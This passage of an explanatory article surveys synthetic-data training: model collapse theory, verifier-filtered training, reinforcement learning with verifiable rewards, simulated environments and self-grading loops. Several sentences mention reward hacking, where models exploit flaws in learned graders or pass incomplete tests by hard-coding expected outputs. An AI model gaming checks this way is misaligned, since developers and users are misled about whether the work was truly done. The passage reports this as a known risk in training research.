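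A simple example of regression, which fits a rule to predict one quantity from others, shows why. Suppose a developer wants to predict a flat's rent from its floor area. In round 1, the developer fits a rule to real rents, which contain random noise. The fitted rule is w₁ = w₀ + e₁, where w₀ is the true rule and e₁ is the error caused by the noise. In each later round, the developer fits a new rule to rents generated for the same flats with the previous rule, plus fresh noise of the same size.

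If each round replaces the data, the errors add up:

wₜ = w₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ

Since the errors are independent, the expected squared error after t rounds is t times that of round 1.

If the developer keeps every batch, the rule that fits the whole pool is the average of the rules that fit each batch. The newest batch agrees with the previous rule apart from its own noise, and it makes up only 1/t of the pool. It therefore moves the rule by only eₜ/t:

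wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t

The expected squared error is now 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² times that of round 1. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error is 100 times its starting value with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

Accumulation limits the damage, but the rule never gets better than it was after round 1, because later rounds add no new information about rents. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves the equivalent for a Gaussian. If a loop starts with real data and then adds only its own outputs, the expected squared error of the estimated mean stays between its starting value and twice that value.

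Increasing the sample size each round can also prevent collapse, even when new data replaces the old. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that simple models collapse unless the data grows fast enough or the developer retains it. In the Gaussian case, starting with 100 values and doubling the number each round would keep the expected variance at about 98 per cent of its original value indefinitely.

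Accumulation can still fail if an earlier step discards information. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies regressions in which a program first ranks variables by how relevant they seem and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Labels from earlier models can distort this ranking so that the program drops a relevant variable, which later fitting can't recover. More data makes the ranking more precise but can't by itself correct a reversed order.

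### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argued that synthetic data can cause collapse even when plenty of real data remains. They analysed linear regression on a mixture in which some examples follow the true rule and the rest follow a slightly different one, the teacher's. With enough data, the fitted rule is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the mixture. If a share p is synthetic, the fit misses the true rule by p times the difference between the rules, and the squared error levels off at

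error floor = p² × D

where D is the teacher's own average squared error. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't lower this floor. Giving real examples more weight doesn't remove it either, unless the weight on synthetic examples falls to almost nothing.

The paper's best-known claim is that as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is true if collapse means that the student's error stops falling as more data is added. Under the paper's formula, however, the error levels off at only one ten-thousandth of the teacher's squared error with 1 per cent synthetic data, and at 9 per cent of it with 30 per cent synthetic data. A student can therefore be far more accurate than its teacher and still count as collapsed.

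The result also assumes that the teacher's error stays fixed while the dataset grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues object that synthetic data in practice is improving as models improve, and by the same formula a smaller D means a lower floor. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their paper isn't a neutral review, but this objection follows directly from the mathematics. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models, using GPT-2 and short stories written by another model, a much simpler setting than web text.

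Strong collapse is compatible with the pretraining gains from mixtures that are about one-third rephrased text. The theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, but a developer with limited text may gain more from extra examples than it loses to the teacher model's errors.

### How much real data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer found an exact condition for a loop to recover the true distribution. In their Gaussian loop, each round adds a batch of real values and values from the current model to the pool, and the fit treats them all alike. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if this sum over all rounds is infinite:

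Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of the pool) = ∞

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is both new and real. With batches of equal size, the newest batch's fraction of the pool falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data in each batch is therefore enough, even 1 per cent. The share can also fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2), which is still 11 per cent in round 10,000, meets the condition, but a share of 1/√t, which is 1 per cent by then, falls too quickly.

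However, convergence can take impractically long. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone. When 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In a pool of a million values, with batches that are 90 to 95 per cent synthetic, detecting and discarding the synthetic values would cut the squared error of the mean about a thousandfold.

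This result does not contradict strong collapse, because the two theorems describe different teachers. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the current model is the teacher, so the teacher's errors shrink as real data arrives, whereas the teacher in Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem never improves.

The Gaussian theorem also assumes that the model can match the true distribution exactly, which real networks can't. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses image generators that introduce new errors in every round. Fresh real data gradually removes old errors. If it makes up a share f of each round's data, an error from m rounds earlier keeps about (1 − f)²ᵐ of its effect. After ten rounds, that is 12 per cent with 10 per cent fresh data and about a millionth with 50 per cent. But if every round adds new errors of at least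 some fixed size, the total error never reaches zero. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar limit when they trained a small image generator. Some real data always helped, but with a high synthetic share the improvement eventually stopped.

Training only on synthetic data doesn't always lead to collapse, although Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as inevitable in this case. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in a network of models learning from each other, whether a model collapses depends on whether it receives data from an unstable source. A student that learns entirely from a stable teacher doesn't collapse, which is why ordinary distillation can work.

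### How a verifier changes the result

The theorems above assume that nothing selects the model's outputs for quality, as a verifier would. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 40 per cent of its attempts. If its successor copies all the attempts, the expected success rate stays at 40 per cent. If the successor copies only attempts that pass a verifier, and the verifier passes 90 per cent of correct attempts and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by nine. The expected success rate then rises to 86 per cent, and a second round raises it to 98 per cent.

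The loop moves towards whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. If the verifier always passes one particular wrong answer, that answer becomes more common relative to correct ones that it sometimes rejects. Selection also doesn't protect variety. If 95 per cent of correct solutions use algebra and 5 per cent use a diagram, a verifier that checks only the final number passes both, but the diagram solutions can still disappear by chance. Models that set their own tasks can lose variety in a similar way. Zhang and Chen cite work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

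### Comparison with real training pipelines

The theorems fit pretraining at a large developer only in part.

| Result | Assumption | In pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Variance shrinks to zero | Each round discards earlier data | Developers keep earlier human-written text |
| Error stays bounded | Each round trains on the whole pool | Developers filter the pool and train on part of it |
| Strong collapse | The teacher's error never shrinks | True of any one teacher, but newer teachers are better |
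| Any fixed real share is enough | The model can match the true distribution exactly | No real network can |

Training on part of an accumulated pool probably matches practice most closely. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error appears to stabilise in experiments of this kind, but no theory explained this when they wrote. Fine-tuning loops in which a model trains only on its latest outputs are closer to replacement, so the pretraining argument doesn't show that they are safe.

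Recent experiments on language models have not settled the long-run effects of training on synthetic text. The 2025 and 2026 studies of rephrased text found clear gains, but they tested only one round of generation, and collapse builds up over many. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) used a repeated loop modelled on the *Nature* experiment and reports that diversity among models reduces the damage. In *SIGMA* (2026), Gu, Pang and colleagues developed a way to monitor such loops. They convert a model's sentences into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculate how widely these spread. A sustained fall in the spread indicates increasingly repetitive output, and the calculation doesn't require access to the model's weights.

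Average performance is better protected than rare knowledge. In the accumulating Gaussian loop, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value, which is tiny if the original dataset is large, and developers begin with trillions of tokens. But for a fact that appears in only three documents, the relevant sample size is three. Keeping those documents prevents the fact from disappearing outright, but if the pool grows tenfold with text that omits it, the fact's share of the training data falls by 90%. The average loss would barely change, so a developer would need to test rare facts directly to notice the decline.

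## Training on outputs that pass an outside check

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use an outside check in training. A developer has the model attempt each problem many times, discards the attempts that fail the check, and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

### How many tries it takes

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that k tries include at least one correct answer is

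1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a success rate of 5 per cent, the chance that all 64 tries fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 per cent, so the developer gets at least one correct answer to train on about 96 per cent of the time. The last column of the table assumes a slightly faulty check that passes every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a correct answer in 64 tries | Correct answers expected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
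|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 12.8 | 4% |
| 5% | 96% | 3.2 | 16% |
| 1% | 47% | 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06 | 91% |

A check that works well on easy problems can therefore fill the training set with wrong answers to hard ones. The formula also applies to only one problem at a time. A model that averages 5 per cent may solve every problem occasionally, or it may always solve the same one in twenty and never the others. In the second case, 64 tries per problem solve no more problems than one try does.

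### From board games to written reasoning

The rules of a board game provide a perfect check. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore promising continuations. If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 per cent but the search spends 60 per cent of its effort on it, training raises the network's figure towards 60. Training also moves the predicted result towards the actual one, which the rules score as a win, draw or loss. The improved network then guides a better search.

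AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a later 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. The four hours make the training look more efficient than it was, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games while 64 trained the network.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* had already named this kind of loop expert iteration in 2017. A slow search acts as the expert, a fast network imitates it as an apprentice, and the improved apprentice helps the next search.

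Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew on expert iteration in *STaR*, which uses a similar loop to train a model on its own written reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples and had it answer 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to generate the next batch. Questions that the model always missed would have added nothing to the training data, so the researchers revealed the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the revealed answer from the prompt before training. The final model scored 72.5 per cent, which was 12.5 percentage points higher than a version trained to answer directly and about as well as a model 30 times larger.

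The check in that experiment was weak, because each question had five options and a random guess would pass one time in five. In early tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that showing the model the answers led to many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so they stopped doing it. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 programming problems. Training on the models' own checked solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. They suspected that the models were overfitting, or becoming too closely tuned to a small set of problems.

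### Learning from failures as well

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses failed attempts, which rejection sampling discards. A program supplies the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after pretraining.

A program that compares numbers or runs tests takes little compute and gives consistent results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that flattery in an answer can't affect those results. DeepSeek chose such checks for reasoning problems because its researchers had seen models exploit flaws in learned graders during large-scale training. Getting a high score this way without doing the task well is called reward hacking.

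*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses an update rule called group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the current model writes a group of G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

J = (1/G) Σ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × D(π‖π_ref)

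Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. J increases when the update raises the probability of an answer with a positive advantage or lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. The clip function limits ρᵢ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so moving ρᵢ beyond that range in one update does not increase J further. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence scaled by β, penalises differences between the updated model π and a reference copy, π_ref.

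Suppose the model gives four answers to the bakery problem, and only one is the correct answer, 30. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 54 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 138 | 0 | −0.58 |

If ε is 0.2, this update stops reinforcing the correct answer once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so unnecessary steps in a correct solution also become more likely.

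If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would affect training only through the penalty for drift. DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 44 per cent of such groups would contain no correct answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. A single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is right.

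### Results from R1-Zero to 2026

DeepSeek first applied the method to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. During training, the single-try score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7 per cent. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. The model's solutions grew longer and included more checking of earlier steps, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

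*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) showed that the method also works on very small models that use tools. The researchers trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, using one machine with four graphics processors. Its average share of exactly correct answers rose from 9.2 per cent to between 27.1 and 30.7 per cent on seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training.

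Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results of three options, even when the researchers measured exact matches. Partial credit for overlapping words worked better. The group update may explain this. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the closest of four attempts says "Curie", an exact-match reward gives all four zero, so the model learns nothing, whereas partial credit favours the closest attempt. The researchers proposed a similar explanation but did not establish it, and they tested one model with three random starting points.

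*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs to make them harder while keeping the outside check. It trained models on the pairs and tested them on chains of three problems. The table shows average accuracy over eight tries.

| Model size, parameters | Trained on original problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
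| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The models improved on chains longer than any in training, which suggests that they learned something about combining steps. The main dispute about the method is whether reinforcement learning can teach such skills or only make existing ones more reliable.

### Whether the training adds new ability

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 measures reliability. Pass@k at a large k measures coverage, which is how many problems the model can solve given many tries and somebody to pick out the correct answers. Reinforcement learning can improve one while reducing the other, as in this invented example with two problems.

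| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 98% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few tries, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. The original models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Distilled models, by contrast, often solved problems that the original model could not, because they had learned new reasoning from their teacher.

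Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in maths, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions behind correct answers to the hardest school problems each model solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenges pass@k itself, and counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, the trained models did better at every k. This stricter test is better suited to maths, but its results are only as reliable as the grading of the reasoning.

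The length of training is another possible explanation. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero. But coverage fell as training continued in the runs they followed, so training for longer with the same procedure would not necessarily help. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes an opposing argument from Liu and colleagues that coverage fails to grow only in fields where the original model was already well trained. The paper concludes that current training mostly preserves existing coverage.

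There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve when the tasks involve tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning did not help a 7-billion-parameter model solve more pure maths problems. On questions where one search depended on the result of another, it added a net four solvable problems, while training the model to imitate expert examples on the same data lost four. These differences are very small and come from one model and 200 training problems.

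*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in a search agent. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two tries exceeded the original model's best score in sixteen. It also solved some training problems that the original had failed sixteen times. These results are good evidence of a large practical gain, but sixteen tries are too few to show that the original couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would fail sixteen times in a row 44 per cent of the time, and Yue and colleagues often saw original models overtake trained ones only when both were given many more tries.

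### Combining skills the model already has

Tests with artificial tasks can come closer to settling the question, because researchers control what the model has seen. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a small model on puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from a few given numbers. Every puzzle whose solution used the pattern A/B + C, or a longer version of it, was removed from the training data. The original model could write the pattern but very rarely used it on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. The model learned to use it after training on the remaining puzzles.

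*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 512 tries per problem. If a model had already learned the component skills, reinforcement learning let it solve combined tasks that it had not solved before, and it still outperformed its earlier version when both were given many tries. If the model had instead memorised examples of the combined tasks, the gap between the two versions had closed by 32 tries.

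A model that has learned separate skills may still not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems this way only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it could solve each part. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on separate skills did not reliably carry over to tasks that combined them. Practice on the combined tasks worked better because it exposed the model to the skills and to how they interact.

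These results make the distinction between "new ability" and "more reliable ability" look less sharp. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 tries, and has only a 12 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the task in 60 per cent of single tries. The model could already do each step, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, this amounts to a new ability.

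The same reasoning explains how training can teach a model to solve problems it never solves at first. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained a model on path-finding puzzles so hard that it received no reward. Once the training also included easier puzzles, the model learned those and then began solving the hard ones.

The small amount of information in the rewards doesn't settle the dispute either. R1-Zero's 5.3 million pass-or-fail results contain at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, which suggests that most of its knowledge came from pretraining. But AlphaZero started from random play and became superhuman with only one result per game, because its search got much more information from the rules than the results contained.

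### Environments for software agents

Developers can get more problems by generating environments. *ReSyn* (2026) treats a synthetic reasoning environment as a source of questions, each paired with a program that checks the answer. The program does not need to be able to solve the problem. For example, it can confirm that a completed timetable has no clashes even if it cannot create one.

A code repository can provide many such problems. A developer can take a working program, put back a bug that somebody once fixed, and ask the model to repair it. The program's tests then serve as the outside check on the repair. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can edit files and run commands without affecting anything else. The tests cover only what their writers thought to test, and a model can pass an incomplete set by hard-coding the expected outputs.

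A sandbox can also contain tools such as a search engine or a booking system. The search agents described above trained in such sandboxes, where the developer knew the correct answer to each question. Tasks that change something in the sandbox are harder to set up, because the checker has to inspect the final state, for example to confirm that the right customer has the right booking and that no other customer's booking has changed.

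### Text worlds run by a language model

A language model can simulate an environment so that a developer doesn't have to program one. The agent writes an action, such as "open the fridge", and the simulator writes what happens next and whether the task is complete. Because the simulator is a model and also checks the result, it can reward an action that would fail in the real environment.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in five text environments that also exist as ordinary programs. They fine-tuned small models on records of agents acting in the real environments, then measured how often the models predicted both the next text and the task's completion status exactly. They also took the actions agents chose in the simulation and replayed them in the real environments. The last column shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' normal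 success rate in the real environments, averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Replay success relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 91% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 92% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 67% |
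| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0% | 48.9% | not measured |

Exact matching is a harsh test for text adventures, where different wording can describe the same situation, and for software tools, whose outputs vary widely. The fine-tuned model still scored 79 per cent on tools by a measure of shared words. Shopping was difficult to simulate because the simulator had to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the replay figure for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

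The averages hide the errors that matter most for training. In the text adventures, the simulator recorded success in every run by a weak agent, GPT-4o-mini, but only 69 per cent of those runs succeeded when replayed. Using the simulator's results as rewards would have rewarded failure in almost a third of the runs. The simulator had been trained on runs by GPT-4o, and weaker agents often took actions that those runs didn't cover. In a separate test, training the science simulator on runs by a mixture of agents made it more reliable for GPT-4o-mini. A model that improves through trial and error can also reach situations missing from its simulator's training data, so the simulator may need new records from the real environment.

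Consulting the simulator more often did not always help either. Li and colleagues had shopping agents predict the outcome before buying and keep browsing if the simulator predicted failure. GPT-4-turbo's real success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent with up to two checks, but only to 25.6 per cent with up to fifty.

Simulated experience can still replace some real experience. In the science environment, 1,000 successful simulated runs trained an agent as well as 1,000 real ones, although the simulator had learned that environment largely from 40,000 recorded real runs. Simulator accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 runs in the three environments with clear rules. The shopping simulator kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, and the tool simulator was still improving at 160,000 samples. Simulation therefore reduces the need for real data most where rules are simple and repeated, because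 a simulator of a varied environment needs much more real data to become reliable.

### Dependence on human experts

People also have to decide what an environment should test and what counts as success. Peter McIntyre heads Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI developers. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise heavily limits this work. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing realistic attacks requires skilled security testers, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop", though he said the constraint could eventually ease.

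McIntyre's company sells expert-built environments, which gives him a reason to stress their value, and his evidence comes from one unusually specialised field. Transformer also reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, which fits his account but doesn't show how much pays for experts. The need for experts probably varies by task. A model can write thousands of timetable puzzles with reliable checkers, because a few lines of code define a valid timetable. But no short program can check whether a legal strategy is sound or a research plan is worth pursuing, so developers need people to write the criteria or another model to judge the result.

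## Models that grade themselves and set their own tasks

When a task has no test suite or answer key, a developer can have a model do the grading. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, is the best-known early example. People wrote a short list of principles about harmful behaviour. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to those principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its preferences replaced human ratings of harm during reinforcement learning, though people still rated helpfulness.

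In self-rewarding language models, which followed in 2024, a single model writes several answers to each request, scores them, and is trained to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones. This training also changes how the model scores answers, because it uses the same weights for writing and scoring.

Majority voting doesn't need a judge. The model answers a question several times, and each answer gets a reward equal to the share of answers that match it. If 10 of 16 attempts at the bakery problem end in 30, each of them gets 10/16, or 0.625, while a lone answer of 75 gets 0.0625.

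*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks training signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. The survey finds that loops with more reliable signals tend to produce larger improvements, but describes this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured result.

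### The generation–verification gap

Self-grading can improve a model only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed a measure of this called the generation–verification gap, the rise in accuracy when a model selects or reweights its answers using its judgement of them. If 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and 55 per cent of the answers it approves are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero.

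Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means making a model's most likely answers even more likely. After sharpening, a model whose most likely answer was already right gives that answer on the first try.

Suppose a model gives three different answers to each of two questions, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. On question A the most common answer is right, but on question B the right answer is the one with 30 per cent. A developer keeps each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes and trains the next model to reproduce what is left. An answer with probability p then has a new probability of

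p′ = p² / Σp²

| Rounds | Question A, correct | Question B, correct | Average | Average chance of a correct answer in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 40% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 45% | 99% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 49% | 93% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 62% |

In the first round, the gap is 16 points on question A and −6 on question B, an average of about 5. Accuracy can rise no higher than 50 per cent, the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer was right. Meanwhile, the model almost stops giving the correct answer to question B.

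A confident mistake is worse, because a majority-vote reward makes the correct answer less likely. Suppose the correct answer is 30, but 15 of 16 attempts give 54 and one gives 30. The group update that DeepSeek used gives the correct attempt an advantage of +3.9 if an outside check sets the reward, but −3.9 if a majority vote does. Once all 16 attempts give 54, they all earn the full reward and every advantage is zero, so the vote cannot correct the mistake.

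### Tests on facts, maths and logic puzzles

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether models can recognise facts they can't yet recall. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and recall caught up sooner on subjects that people write about more.

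Self-grading might therefore help a model use facts it has half learned, but it is less suited to facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model grading itself in this state would approve outdated answers.

A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't reliably get better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, either to solve them or only to judge their own solutions. The table shows how accurately the models then judged another model's solutions, and their average scores on six maths benchmarks.

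| Parameters | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Learning to solve problems improved the largest model's judgement by 4.4 points, so the researchers' conclusion that it doesn't improve judgement is too strong for that model. More surprisingly, models that learned to judge became about as good at solving problems as models that learned to solve them. The largest model trained to judge also used only about a quarter as many tokens per solution. However, the labels used to train the models to judge came from an answer key, so this experiment does not show that a model can teach itself to judge.

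In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles without an answer key. Each puzzle describes a group of people, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which people are liars. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and checked each one repeatedly. The researchers discarded solutions on which its verdicts were too evenly split, then trained it to prefer the ones it had approved. For comparison, they trained the same model with true labels. The table shows the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters on puzzles with two to eight people.

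| Training | Own grades | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Another round on puzzles with 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Self-grading captured nearly two-thirds of the gain from true labels, but repeating it on the same puzzles soon brought little further improvement. Accuracy rose to 43.3 per cent in the second round and 44.1 per cent in the third. These figures show the method at its best, because they are the highest results from four grading thresholds. In the third round, only one of the four thresholds gave a result above the second-round score.

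Model size affected the results. With 1 billion parameters, self-grading improved accuracy by only 0.6 points. With 12 billion, the researchers also had the model revise solutions it judged wrong, and its accuracy reached 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent from true labels. That comparison covers only one round, so it is unclear whether the larger model would stay as close to the true-label result over several. Qi and colleagues also found that self-grading improved single-try accuracy but barely changed the share of puzzles solved in 32 tries, as the sharpening account predicts.

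The gains were much smaller on ordinary maths, where a flawed argument can look convincing. After the 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own grades for open-ended problems, its score on a standard maths test rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent.

### Models that write their own problems

When a model also writes its own questions, the training loop needs no human-written problem set. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a proposer that writes tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that provides feedback.

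In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one language model is both proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter is the verifier. As proposer, the model might write a program that reverses a word and removes its vowels, along with the input "robot". The interpreter runs the program and returns "tbr". The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples.

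R-Zero, also from 2025, has no interpreter. Its proposer writes maths questions, its solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts that agree with that label:

r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the attempts give the most common answer, 0.5 when three-quarters do, and 0 when all do. This is meant to produce questions of medium difficulty, which give the group update a mix of rewards to compare. But the reward is based on agreement rather than accuracy, so it favours questions that split the vote, where the most common answer is less likely to be right.

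A model can learn from its own questions because some problems are much easier to write than to solve. Multiplying 17 by 23 to get 391, for example, is easier than finding the factors of 391. A model that can multiply can therefore write factoring problems with known answers and train on them. Liu and colleagues argue that this creates no new information in the strict sense but can turn knowledge the model couldn't readily use into a skill. The model stops improving this way once it has mastered the problems it knows how to write.

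### Why the gains stop

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At several points they had the model attempt the same 500 maths problems eight times each.

| Round | Correct on one try | Solved in eight tries | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
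| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Sharpening alone would have made the model's answers somewhat less varied but left its single-try accuracy near the peak, as in the two-question example. Here accuracy fell by a third from that peak, so the loop was also damaging skills the model already had.

To find out when a loop runs out of new material, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers from each round and measured how well it predicted those from the next. Their learnable information gain is the difference in average loss:

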